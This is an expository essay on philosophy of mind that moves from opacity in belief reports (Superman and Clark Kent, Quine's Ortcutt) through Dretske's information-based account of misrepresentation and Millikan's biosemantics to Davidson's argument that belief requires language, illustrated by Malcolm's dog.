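# From misrepresentation to belief: false content and the opacity of propositional attitudes

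## What misrepresentation, belief and opacity are

In the philosophy of mind and language, opacity is a feature of the sentences with which people report beliefs, desires and hopes: put one name in place of another name for the same thing, and a true report can become false. The usual example comes from the Superman stories, which philosophers treat as fact for the purpose. Lois Lane, a newspaper reporter, adores Superman. She is indifferent to her colleague Clark Kent. They are the same man, and she does not know it. The following inference is the central case in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem*:

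1. Superman is Clark Kent.
2. Lois believes that Superman can fly.
3. So Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly.

The substitution of identicals is the rule that if two terms refer to the same thing, either can replace the other. In most sentences, the replacement keeps a true sentence true. For example, Istanbul is Constantinople and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. But the rule seems to fail when applied to Lois's beliefs. Lois believes that Superman can fly, and Superman is Clark, but it seems false that Lois believes that Clark can fly, since she would sincerely deny it.

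There is an argument for calling the conclusion false, beyond the fact that it sounds false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives it with strength in place of flight. Lois sincerely says "Clark Kent is not strong", and people presumably believe what they sincerely and competently say, so she believes that Clark is not strong. She also believes that Superman is strong. If the names can change places, she believes that Clark is strong as well, and now she believes a proposition together with its negation. That would make her irrational, which she plainly isn't. She is missing a fact. (Some philosophers, the Naive Russellians, accept the substitution as valid all the same.)

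The first premise, that Superman is Clark Kent, is true whether or not Lois knows it, so her ignorance of it doesn't explain why the inference fails. It explains why she doesn't draw the conclusion herself, but not how a sound rule could take anyone else from truths to a falsehood. The rule would even imply that she isn't ignorant. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Lois surely realizes that Superman is Superman, so by substitution she realizes that Superman is Clark Kent.

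### Content and error

Believing and hoping are among the states that philosophers call propositional attitudes. Speakers report them with a "that" clause or something equivalent, as in "Galileo believes that the earth moves" and "Pia hopes that it will rain", two examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*. The clause gives the attitude's content, which is how the state represents the world. The content determines when the state is correct. Galileo's belief is true if the earth moves and false if it doesn't. A desire works the other way round, since the world has to match its content, and the desire is unsatisfied until it does.

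Things without minds can have content too, at least in a loose sense. Jeff Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, counts the needle of a fuel gauge as being about the amount of fuel in the tank, just as the lines on a map are about streets. Being about something is called intentionality. The name "Zeus" also has it, even though Zeus doesn't exist, because it purports to pick someone out.

Misrepresentation here means having false content. A fuel gauge misrepresents when its needle sticks at half and the tank is empty, and so does a map that shows a lake where there is none. The entry *Information and Content* requires any acceptable theory of content to allow for such errors. This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Tree rings depend on past growth, but if something else produced the rings, they were never a sign of growth, so they can't be a false sign of it. A theory of misrepresentation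 has to identify what fixes the needle's content even when the needle doesn't match the fuel level.

### Intentionality with a "t", intensionality with an "s"

The words "intention", "intentionality" and "intensionality" look similar but mean different things. An intention is a state of mind aimed at doing something or bringing it about, which makes it one propositional attitude among many. Intentionality is aboutness in general. Intensionality, with an "s", is a property of places in sentences. To test for it, Speaks replaces a word or phrase in a sentence with another that has the same reference. If this can change the truth of the whole sentence, the place is intensional. Philosophers often use "intensionality" where others say "opacity", and this report uses "opacity" for both from here on.

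In 1957 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm proposed that opacity in a report is the mark of intentionality in the thing reported. This would turn a hard question about minds into a test on sentences, but the test fails in both directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of the French novelist Romain Gary, who also went by the name of Ajar. Anyone who saw Gary saw Ajar, whether or not they knew it, so a report of seeing him stays true when one name replaces the other. Yet seeing is surely about what one sees. (One can save Chisholm's test by denying that plain seeing has intentionality, but that is a large concession.) In the other direction, suppose that exactly the same animals have hearts and kidneys. Mammals run a greater risk of heart failure than flatworms because they have hearts, not because they have kidneys. Replacing "have hearts"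 with "have kidneys" therefore makes a true sentence false, even though the sentence isn't about anyone's mind.

So a report's opacity alone is poor evidence that the thing it describes has a mind. This matters a lot when the thing is a frog or a piece of software.

### Venus and the man in the brown hat

The German logician Gottlob Frege raised the problem in 1892. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, the first as seen in the evening and the second as seen in the morning. Nobody learns anything from "Hesperus is Hesperus", but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can come as a surprise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Ava sees the planet and believes that Hesperus is shining, but does not believe that Phosphorus is shining, because she takes "Phosphorus" to name some other planet. Frege answered that a name has a sense as well as a reference. The sense is the way the name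 presents the thing, so "Hesperus is shining" and "Phosphorus is shining" express different thoughts. Frege added that inside a belief report, a name refers to its usual sense instead of to the planet, which is why swapping one name for the other can turn a true report into a false one.

The word "opaque" comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (Quine 1956) gives the example of Ralph, who has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and thinks he is a spy. Ralph also knows vaguely of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he once saw at the beach and does not think is a spy. Both are Bernard J. Ortcutt. The report "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" is opaque because replacing "the man in the brown hat" with "the man seen at the beach" turns it from true to false. But one can also report that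 Ralph believes *of* Ortcutt that he is a spy. This report is transparent because it stays true under any name or description of Ortcutt. The difficulty with transparent reports is that Ralph also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy. Quine accepted both reports but denied that they show Ralph contradicting himself, since Ralph does not believe that anyone is both a spy and not a spy.

Transparent reports are common in ordinary speech. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, Sally watches a man laugh across a room and thinks that he is happy. She doesn't know that he is her brother. A speaker can truly say of Sally's brother that she believes him to be happy, without committing to any claim about how she thinks of him. Similarly, someone can say that a dog believes of the mail carrier that he is dangerous without committing to any claim about how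 the dog thinks of him.

### A scale of substitutions

Swaps come in several kinds, and a state or report that resists one of them may give way to another.

| What changes places | Example | What ties the pair together |
|---|---|---|
| Co-referring names | "Superman" and "Clark Kent" | There is only one individual |
| Predicates coextensive by accident | "is a car in my garage" and "is a Bentley racing car", where the garage happens to hold the only three ever built | How things happen to stand |
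| Predicates coextensive by law of nature | "has a current flowing through it" and "has a voltage across it", said of an ordinary wire | Physics |
| Predicates coextensive by necessity | "is an equilateral triangle" and "is an equiangular triangle" | There is no possible exception |

Quite simple devices can carry information about one thing without carrying information about another that only happens to accompany it. A compass carries information about where the North Pole is. Polar bears live in that direction, but no law of nature puts them there, so the compass carries no information about where the bears are, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The American philosopher Fred Dretske made the general point in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), where he imagines surroundings in which all spheres happen to be plastic. A nerve cell's activity could still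 depend on a thing being spherical but not on its being plastic, and the cell would then carry the information that the thing is spherical without the information that it is plastic.

The devices cannot indicate one quantity without also indicating any other that a law of nature ties to it. If a law ties current to voltage, a galvanometer that indicates the current also indicates the voltage, however carefully we build it. But a person who doesn't know the law can believe that a current is flowing without believing anything about voltage.

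Contents that are necessarily equivalent pose a still harder problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) calls anything "hyperintensional" if it distinguishes between contents that are true in exactly the same possible circumstances, and belief appears to do so. People are more hopeful when they hear that an application has a 40 per cent chance of success than when they hear that it has a 60 per cent chance of failure. Fermat's Last Theorem and "if Rome is in Italy, then Rome is in Italy" are both true in every possible circumstance, yet believing the second takes no effort, while the proof of the first was news. A theory that identifies a content with the set of circumstances in which it is true counts these two as one belief. How finely contents should be distinguished is unsettled, and the entry describes the structure of the whole area as not yet well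 understood.

Names come first in the table because they are the familiar case, but they are not the easiest. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a proper name picks out the same individual in every possible circumstance. If he was right, there is no possible circumstance in which Superman flies and Clark Kent doesn't, so the swap that Lois resists is as hard to explain as the one in the triangle example. Descriptions such as "the man in the brown hat" are easier, because somebody else might have worn the hat. Lawful dependence doesn't explain the case of names either, since a radar dish that tracks Superman also tracks Clark Kent. The example of the compass and the polar bears, whatever it shows about information, therefore doesn't explain why Lois resists the swap.

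### Three things called opacity

People who ask whether an animal, a child or a machine "has" opacity may be asking about sentences, about how the creature's own states are organized, or about what it understands of others. Any of these can be true without the others, and people who seem to disagree are often talking about different ones.

Opacity in Quine's sense is a property of sentences. It depends partly on the reporter's language, and the creature described needs no language. Quine was willing to describe a mouse's fear of a cat as the mouse's "fearing true" an English sentence. He compared this to calling a prehistoric ocean current clockwise, which is accurate even though there were no clocks then. He also granted that the line between creatures that believe something and those that don't quite believe it is vague. The opacity of a sentence about a mouse may therefore come from English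 and reveal little about the mouse.

Lois treats one man as two. She would like a date with Superman but has no interest in one with Clark. This is true whether or not anyone reports her beliefs, and it affects what she does, though it would presumably end if she learned that they are the same man. This is a fact about how a thinker organizes information, and an investigator could look for it in a creature that has never uttered a sentence, although doing so may be difficult.

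Superman knows that he is also Clark Kent, and to keep his secret he has to foresee that Lois will look to Superman for rescue and ignore the reporter at the next desk. To do that, he needs beliefs about her beliefs, and he must understand that what she believes about him depends on how she is thinking of him. Psychologists have studied beliefs about beliefs since 1978, when the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind". But a creature could treat one thing as two without ever suspecting that anyone else did the same. So a child who fails a test about what Lois will do has shown a limit in understanding Lois, but the child's own beliefs might be just as fine-grained as hers.

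### From false content to belief

A stuck fuel gauge misrepresents how much fuel is in the tank, but nobody thinks the gauge has a belief about it. Naturalistic theories of content, which try to explain aboutness in physical and biological terms without first assuming a mind, have mostly concentrated on explaining misrepresentation. Even Dretske, who developed one of these theories, called the capacity for error only "one aspect of intentionality". In describing Dretske's account, the philosopher Stephen Stich called a state that has the function of signalling something and also shapes behaviour "a belief, or at least a proto-belief". The essay *Toward a naturalistic theory of rational intentionality* calls what these theories explain "frog-like" intentionality.

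Views differ on what more a theory must explain to account for belief, once it has explained how a state can be false. One view is that nothing of a new kind is needed, because belief is built from natural signs and the functions that learning or evolution gives them, and more of these signs and functions explain its finer grain. Another is that language is needed, since only a creature with language can have states that distinguish Superman from Clark Kent. A third is that animals and machines have beliefs only in part, because their states have some of the features that make a state a belief but lack others. A fourth traces opacity to the way a mind stores its beliefs, so that Lois can keep information in two places even though all of it is about the same man.

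## The view that belief is built up from natural signs and functions

Dretske wanted a recipe for a mind with no mental ingredients. In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, Dretske (2000) defends roughly the principle in the title. He grants that making a thing isn't enough for understanding it, since his son once assembled a television from a kit without understanding how television works. The builder also has to know what the parts are and how they work. The basic ingredient in Dretske's recipe is information, and the product is a belief.

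### Information

It is tempting to think of information as something that minds read into events. Dretske thought this got things backwards, since a theory of mind is supposed to explain how anything comes to do such reading. Dretske therefore defined information in terms of probability:

A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if P(*s* is *F*, given *r* and *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F*, given *k* alone) < 1.

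The letter *k* stands for what the receiver already knows about the possible states of *s*. A gauge can carry information even when nobody reads it, in which case *k* is empty.

Let *s* be the tank of a borrowed car, and let *F* be "has some fuel left". The driver doesn't know whether there is any fuel, so the probability on *k* alone is below 1. Then she sees that the gauge reads a quarter. If the gauge works, so that it would not read a quarter when the tank was empty, the probability rises to 1 and the reading carries the information that there is fuel. If the driver has just filled the tank herself, the second condition fails, because she already knows there is fuel. If gauges of this make stick so often that an empty tank is a real possibility when they read a quarter, the first condition fails, and the reading doesn't carry the information even when there happens to be fuel.

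For a signal to carry the information that something is so, the probability that it is so, given the signal, must be 1, for several reasons. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that there is fuel (probability 0.91) and the information that the oil is fine (also 0.91) without carrying the information that both are so, since the joint probability can drop to about 0.83. Information would also be lost along a chain of signals, even if every link passed on what it received. And no lower threshold matches what people count as knowing. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

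An obvious objection is that no real instrument meets this standard, since springs weaken and a prankster could always tamper with the needle. Dretske replied that we treat some conditions as fixed when we talk about information, much as we ignore the air molecules in a refrigerator when we call it empty. He granted that the choice of these conditions is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. This is a significant concession because he wanted information to exist in the world before any minds did, though he thought ordinary talk of knowledge has the same looseness.

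### Some opacity and no error

As the example of the plastic spheres showed, when two conditions go together only by accident, a signal can carry the information, in this sense, that one holds without the information that the other does. Likewise, if your cousin happens to be Susan's husband, a signal can carry the information that he is your cousin without the information that he is Susan's husband.

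When a law ties two conditions together, as with current and voltage, a signal that carries information about one also carries information about the other. Likewise, any signal that carries the information that a glass holds water also carries the information that it holds oxygen atoms.

Slater's dissertation on Dretske and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), traces the small amount of opacity in information to the laws of nature. Suppose it is a law that all A are B, and all B happen to be C. Then all A are C, but that isn't a law. So statements of law are opaque, and information inherits their opacity. Dretske found the result encouraging. He wrote that if opacity marks the mental, then voltmeters and thermometers show "traces of mentality".

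*Dretske's Compass*, a course page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that anything with a property whose ascription does not allow substitution has aboutness of its own. The second is that ascribing "indicates magnetic north" to a compass does not allow substitution. The first premise is one half of Chisholm's test, and the example of hearts and kidneys counts against that half. A compass does have this opacity, but so does anything else that depends lawfully on its surroundings.

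Information, like the tree rings, can't be false. As Dretske put it, false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

An instrument can also be capable of error without distinguishing between quantities that vary together. In a wire of fixed resistance, current and voltage rise and fall together, so the maker of a meter could mark the dial in amperes or in volts. If the needle jams, the reading is false on either scale. The printed label, not the mechanism, determines whether the meter is wrong about the current or the voltage, and the label comes from somebody who already has both concepts. Error and opacity therefore need separate explanations, even for instruments, and Dretske listed them as two respects in which information falls short of belief.

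### How a state acquires a function

Dretske makes room for error by appealing to function. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain spot because blue ink on maps has the function of carrying that information. If the mapmaker is ignorant or careless, a particular patch may fail to perform this function, and the map is then wrong. The patch still means water because it belongs to a type of mark that has this function. Dretske explained in 1988 that error matters because a system's power to get things right is "something approximating meaning" only if the system can also get things wrong. Frances Egan quotes the passage in *How to Think about Mental Content*.

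Mapmakers have minds, however, so the recipe can't include functions that they assign. Dretske needed a function that nobody assigns, and he proposed that learning supplies it. A teacher shows a child birds and things that aren't birds and corrects her mistakes, until some structure in her brain responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. (To Dretske, how children manage this was "a miracle".) The structure now has the function of carrying that information. When the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the airplane has activated a structure that developed to signal birds, and she has a false belief.

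The same account faces a problem about substitution. Suppose the child learns "water" from samples of water. Every sample contains oxygen atoms, so every signal she receives during the lessons carries the information that oxygen atoms are present. Why does she acquire a concept of water and not a concept of oxygen?

Dretske's answer depends on which features of a signal cause the response to it. Suppose your friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. Any knocking as loud could frighten a fly or disturb the people upstairs, but only the pattern carries the information that your friend has arrived. If the pattern makes you believe that, you are responding to that information. An experimenter can also test which features cause the child's response. Rust and air contain oxygen atoms but aren't water. If the child doesn't call them water, her response doesn't depend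 on whichever features of the signals carried the information about oxygen.

This is a good answer and easy to test, but it works only if some samples have one property without the other. Rust and air meet this condition for oxygen and water, since both contain oxygen but neither is water. No sample is water without being H₂O, and no triangle has three equal sides without having three equal angles, so Dretske needed a different answer for these pairs of properties.

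### The three orders of intentionality

Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* ranks contents by which substitutions can change them, and Slater sets out the ranking in detail. A content has first-order intentionality if it can change when one predicate is swapped for another that applies to the same things by accident. Information meets this condition. A content with second-order intentionality can also change when the predicates apply to the same things because of a law of nature. A content with third-order intentionality, which beliefs have, can change even when the predicates apply to the same things by logical necessity.

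Getting from the first order to the third is difficult because every signal carries too much information. If Alice says aloud that Susan is in the library, her utterance can carry that information and also the information that Susan is in the library or at the beach. It even carries the information that Alice is alive, since she must be alive to speak. Dretske compared these pieces of information to nested shells. The information that something is a square contains the information that it is a rectangle, which in turn contains the information that it is a parallelogram. He identified the content of a belief with the outermost shell, the piece of information that contains all the rest. A state whose outermost shell is "square" has the content that a thing is a square but not the content that it is a rectangle, even though every square must be a rectangle.

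A system has to discard information to produce a state like this. When you look at an apple in a bowl, you see its colour, its size and the orange next to it, but the belief that it is an apple leaves all this out. You can see 28 people at a glance in a well-lit room without believing that there are 28, because you haven't counted. Dretske held that a system recognizes something only if it discards information in this way, and that a machine which merely passed on everything it received would recognize nothing.

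Slater finds an unargued assumption here. A cheap tape recorder loses plenty of information, but Dretske denied that this gives it beliefs, because the loss is indiscriminate and belief requires selective loss. A bookbinder who trims a manuscript too far removes the information in the last line without selecting it, since he cut there because of where the line stood on the page. Selecting a piece of information means responding to it because of what it is about. Slater objects that Dretske builds this ability into his account of belief without showing that his definition requires it. I think she has found the step where his account is most likely to presuppose something mental.

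The shells also don't help when each of two contents contains the other. All water is H₂O and all H₂O is water, so neither content is the outer shell. For such pairs, Dretske looked at how a thinker's concepts are put together. The concept of H₂O has the concepts of hydrogen and oxygen as parts, but a child can have a concept of water without having either of them. Similarly, someone can believe that two is even without believing that the smallest prime is even, because only the second belief uses the concept of a prime. But if two equivalent concepts are both simple, with no parts to distinguish them, Dretske counted them as one. He said that separating them would go beyond the ordinary understanding of belief.

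That last claim is hard to accept. "Gorse" and "furze" are two words for the same yellow-flowered shrub. Someone who learned the words in different counties might well believe that gorse is prickly and wonder whether furze is, even if neither concept has parts that explain the difference. Names raise the same problem. Dretske's account in the 1981 book covers beliefs of the form "this is *F*", where "this" is whatever object caused the state in the right way. His orders of intentionality therefore grade only the substitution of predicates. The object position stays transparent, so one name for the object can replace another. Superman causes both Lois's beliefs about Superman and her beliefs about Clark Kent. Dretske could say that her two names stand for compound concepts, such as "the man in the cape" and "the reporter with glasses". If they don't, then by his rule about simple concepts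 she has one belief where she seems to have two.

### Bacteria and learning

In a 1986 paper, "Misrepresentation", Dretske started again from natural signs, with a looser standard. A ringing doorbell means that someone is at the door, though no strict law guarantees it. This is partly because squirrels don't ring doorbells. Slater reports him as saying that if doorbells were made of nuts, the ringing might no longer mean that someone is there. She argues that the looser standard has a drawback, because the small amount of opacity in information came from strict laws. Once a local regularity is enough to make one thing a sign of another, it is less clear why a sign of one condition should not also be a sign of any other condition that merely accompanies it locally.

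The paper's best-known example is a kind of ocean bacterium that contains tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line it up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward to the north, so following it takes the bacterium down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would poison it. If somebody moves the bacterium to the southern hemisphere, its magnets steer it up towards the surface and it dies.

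Whether the bacterium has misrepresented anything depends on the function of its magnets. If their function is to indicate where there is less oxygen, they have failed, and the bacterium was in error. If it is to indicate the direction of the field, they worked perfectly and the bacterium was merely unlucky. Both descriptions fit the history of how the magnets helped its ancestors survive, and Dretske would not count this as a clear case of error. The example also shows that explaining error is harder to separate from determining what is represented than the jammed meter suggests. The meter is wrong about both quantities at once, so it is in error whichever one it represents. In the south, however, the field no longer points toward less oxygen, so nobody can say whether the bacterium is in error without first deciding which of the two it represents.

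Dretske thought that learning by association could settle the matter. An animal may first recognize a predator by its shape, then learn its smell, and later the sound it makes in dry leaves. Over the animal's life, its internal alarm is correlated with the predator rather than with any single cue. So the alarm has the function of indicating the predator, and a harmless animal with the right smell can set off a false alarm. Slater objects that the argument shows at best that such error is logically possible, when Dretske had set out to show that the laws of nature allow it in a system described in purely physical terms.

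Dretske's 1988 book, *Explaining Behavior*, gives learning a still larger role. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the idea with a thermostat. A drop in temperature below 68°F triggers the heater, but the drop has this effect because somebody wired the thermostat to the heater and not to the washing machine. Dretske thought that beliefs explain behaviour in this second way, by explaining why an internal state has the effect it does. Suppose an animal is in internal state C when food is behind a door, and pushing the door brings a reward. Learning then connects C to the pushing because C indicates food. From then on C has the function of indicating food, and because it also helps control the animal's behaviour, Dretske calls it a belief.

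Explanations that use "because" are opaque, as the hearts and kidneys showed. It can be true that learning connected C to the movement because C indicated food, and false that it did so because C indicated something brown that was always there too. This lets Dretske distinguish contents more finely than indication alone could. Lockery and Stich (1989) use an example about butterflies to question whether the distinctions are fine enough. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails to produce representation at all, though he thinks the failure points towards a better theory.

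Ludwig raises two difficulties of a different kind. First, C acquires its function only once it already causes the movement, so the function can't explain why C came to cause it. C came to cause the movement because it indicated food, which it did before it represented anything. Second, beliefs have no fixed effects. If you believe that I have insulted you, you may insult me back, hit me, plot my downfall or do nothing, depending on what else you believe and want. A reward can attach one state to one kind of movement, but it is hard to see how it could train a state to work with an open-ended set of other states according to what each is about.

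The timing objection threatens Dretske's account of why people act, but even if it succeeds, he could keep his account of content. The objection from insults matters more here, because Lois's two beliefs affect her behaviour only in combination with her other beliefs and her desires. A theory of belief that covers opacity therefore has to include an account of how states combine.

### What the users of a signal need

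The American philosopher Ruth Millikan also builds belief from biological functions. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of course notes on her 1989 paper, contrasts her account with Dretske's, in which content depends on what produces a signal. Millikan holds that content depends on the "consumer", the mechanism or animal that uses the signal, and on what evolution selected that consumer to do with it.

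Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger. Because they are cautious, they often slap when there is none, so the probability of danger given a slap is well below 1. The slap is therefore a poor natural sign of danger, but it still means danger, because the other beavers' response helps them only if there is some. David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, applies the same analysis to monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at a second and look down at a third. The calls are about leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because each response would help a monkey survive when that predator is near.

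Millikan can also determine what the bacterium's magnets represent. The magnetic field moves them, but the bacterium needs to get away from oxygen, not to go north as such. The magnets therefore represent the way to safer water, and in the southern hemisphere they misrepresent it. Her theory easily accounts for error, and it uses what matters to the user to choose between two conditions that Dretske's theory could not choose between. But this is a choice between things to represent, and the bacterium has no second way of thinking about the safer water. The choice therefore doesn't address Lois's trouble, which involves two ways of representing one thing.

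Millikan doesn't claim that bacteria have beliefs like ours. Her favourite case between bacteria and humans is the honeybee. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the dance conveys the direction of the nectar to other bees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to States of Affairs* describes how she uses the comparison to ask what functions human language has. Millikan (1995) points out in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that such a dance both describes where the nectar is and directs the bees to it. A purely descriptive state is harder to use, because it has to be combined with a goal through practical inference before it can lead to action.

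"Biosemantics" lists six differences between human representations and simple signals of this sort. The right-hand column below adds to Millikan's list by relating each difference to Lois.

| What human representations have | The simpler case | Bearing on opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Elements that stand for something other than themselves | The time and place of a beaver's slap stand for the time and place of the danger | Some: a place that stands for itself has no second name |
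| Storage for later use | A slap does its work at once | Some: Lois's two sets of beliefs have to last |
| Pure commands | A bee dance describes and directs together | Little |
| Inference | A dance leads more or less straight to flight | A great deal: opacity shows up in conclusions that a thinker doesn't draw |
| Information about identity | Bees need not work out that two dances concern one patch of flowers | The most: this is what Lois lacks |
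| Negation, with truth and falsity as opposites | A dance gives a direction and has no way to deny one | Some: Lois can deny of Clark what she affirms of Superman |

Inference and identity matter most, and they work together. Lois has stored the beliefs that Superman can fly and that Clark sits at the next desk. She could conclude that someone at the next desk can fly, but only if she took both beliefs to be about one man. A creature that never combines stored beliefs could not miss a conclusion in this way. Once a creature can treat two representations as being about the same thing, it can also fail to do so when they are. Millikan later wrote at length about how a mind marks sameness.

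### A difference of degree

In its strongest form, the view holds that no step in this series requires a new kind of ingredient. A state indicates something, then acquires the function of indicating it, then guides behaviour. The system learns to discard irrelevant information, build compound concepts, and store and combine what it has learned. Each step adds a capacity that a physical system could gain through evolution or learning, and makes the contents finer or lets them do more. On this account, there is no reason to expect a sharp line between systems that have beliefs and those that don't, just as there is none between children and adults. Dretske said that what separates people from voltmeters and radios "is our degree of intentionality", meaning the sophisticated way people process, encode and use information.

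The word "degree" may be misleading, because it suggests a single scale, and substitution fails for different reasons in the two cases. A compass indicates north but not the location of polar bears, because no law connects the two. Lois's beliefs about Superman don't carry over to Clark because she doesn't know they are the same person, and they would carry over if she found out. A compass can't learn anything that would change what it indicates. Adding more of the compass's kind of opacity would therefore not produce the kind found in Lois's beliefs.

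A defender can give up the single scale and keep the rest. They would then claim that we should expect ignorance of an identity in any system that stores information, draws inferences from it and has to work out which pieces concern the same thing. None of these abilities is mysterious, and evolution or learning could provide them all. This version of the view seems to me the one worth arguing about, and it depends on whether a creature could have inference, identity and negation before it had a language to express them.

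## The view that belief needs language

The philosopher Donald Davidson held that a creature without language has no beliefs, and so has nothing to draw inferences from or to deny. He argued for this mainly in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). "Rational Animals" states the thesis as "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language". By a thought he meant any propositional attitude, and by having language he meant being able to speak and to interpret others' speech. He did not think that thinking is a kind of silent talking, or that every thought needs a sentence to express it.

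This leaves little room for Dretske's "degree of intentionality". Davidson allowed for borderline cases, but he thought that attitudes come only in large sets, because one belief requires many others, along with desires and intentions. The step from having no attitudes to having any is therefore large.

### Malcolm's dog

Davidson took his main example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, who used it to argue that dogs think. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this, and he rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. People watching from a window would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost certainly be right.

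A dog that barks up an oak when the cat is in another tree seems clearly to misrepresent where the cat is. Suppose that it does, and that some state in the dog has the function of tracking the cat and now represents the cat as being in the oak. Davidson asks whether that state is a belief.

Davidson granted that people explain and sometimes predict what animals do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. The method works for dogs and even frogs, and nobody has a practical alternative. But he didn't think this proved that the animals have beliefs. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might find no better way to explain a missile's path than to suppose that it wants to destroy an airplane. The observer could be justified but would still be wrong, since the better explanation is that the missile's builders had that desire. Davidson admitted that the dog is a harder case,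 because its behaviour is far more varied and we often have no better explanation of it. He therefore had to identify something that belief requires and the dog lacks.

### The argument from opacity

Davidson's first argument turns the substitution test on the dog:

1. If the dog believes that the cat went up that oak, he thinks of the oak in some particular way and not in others.
2. Nothing that a creature without speech does can determine which way that is.
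3. So nobody is justified in attributing this belief to the dog, or any other particular belief.

The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and it may be the tree that the cat climbed the last time the dog chased it. Davidson found it hard to make sense of asking whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or up the same tree as last time. These questions would make good sense if the dog could answer them. Even a person's silent behaviour can be obscure, as in an example from "Thought and Talk" that Couto (2022) discusses in *Can There be Thought Without Words?* Someone pulls on both ends of a string. She might be seeing which hand wins, but then she says that she wants to break the string.

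One reply, proposed by the philosopher David Armstrong, is that the report about the dog is transparent, meaning that it identifies the tree without describing how the dog thinks of it. Davidson answered that a transparent report only saves the speaker from having to find the dog's description, and still implies that the dog has one. This seems right, since Ralph can't believe anything of Ortcutt without thinking of him in some way.

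The argument's conclusion is about what observers can justify, and it takes several further steps to reach the claim that the dog has no beliefs. Danón (2016), in *Opacidad referencial y atribución intencional a animales sin lenguaje*, points out two gaps between them. An observer can lack a good reason to accept a claim without having a reason to reject it. She can also lack grounds for attributing any particular belief to the dog while having good grounds for thinking that he has some beliefs. Similarly, someone who overhears a conversation in a language she doesn't know can't report what the speakers are saying, but she can be fairly sure that they are saying something.

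Davidson assumed that an observer can, in favourable circumstances, tell what an agent believes, though he said he wasn't defending this assumption. It implies that if nobody could tell what the dog believes under any circumstances, the dog believes nothing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn took him to be arguing that a creature has no thoughts if nobody can verify what they are. They rejected that principle, and Davidson denied relying on it. Without it, the argument from opacity shows at most that we cannot tell which beliefs the dog has.

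It may not show even that. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), objects to Davidson's exclusive reliance on linguistic evidence. Sensible and predictable behaviour can be evidence of belief without being proof of it, just as a rash is evidence of Lyme disease although some people have one without the other. Roskies also objects to the move from opacity to language. Even if beliefs are opaque and language can account for their opacity, it doesn't follow that believers need language. Something else might also account for it, and Davidson gave no argument to rule that out. Even if beliefs had to be in something like a language, it might be an internal one of the kind Jerry Fodor proposed, which a dog could have without understanding English.

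Some of the rival descriptions of the oak are also easier to test than Davidson suggested. If the dog thinks that the cat is in the same tree as last time, then changing which tree the cat climbed last time should change where the dog looks. If dogs never respond to the age of trees in any experiment, there is no reason to say that this dog is thinking about the oldest tree. Dretske separated water from oxygen in the same way, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports similar proposals from philosophers who want to determine what animals think by studying what they can discriminate. The method fails when two descriptions pick out the same tree in every situation the dog could meet.

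### What partial knowledge can provide

Danón accepts, for the sake of argument, that behaviour alone can never reveal exactly how an animal thinks of something. She argues that we can still know a good deal about its beliefs and desires, and that we can often tell what they are about. If a dog digs where he buried a bone yesterday and stops when he finds it, that is good evidence that he wanted the bone, whatever he takes a bone to be, though it doesn't show what else he would count as one.

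We can also have evidence that an animal represents a thing in more than one way. Danón imagines an animal that collects a nut, carries it around until a fight breaks out and then throws it at an enemy. Another time, it cracks a nut and eats it. She argues that if mental states explain both actions, they must be different states, one representing the nut as something like a weapon and the other as something like food. She contrasts this animal with a toad that has only one fixed response to flies. In her view, if the toad represents a passing fly as something to eat, a report that it represents the fly as dangerous would be nonsense rather than false, because the toad has no such way of representing anything. She thinks substitution can genuinely fail only for a creature with at least two ways of representing the same thing.

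Finally, some descriptions of an animal's state are better than others, even if none is exactly right. When a monkey picks a fruit and eats it, "food", "fruit" and "banana" are all closer to how it sees the fruit than "weapon" or "something to throw". When it throws the fruit, the last two are closer. Danón would say that the monkey sees a "fruit", using quotation marks to show that its concept resembles ours without matching it. The resemblance lies in what triggers the state, how it interacts with other states and what the animal then does.

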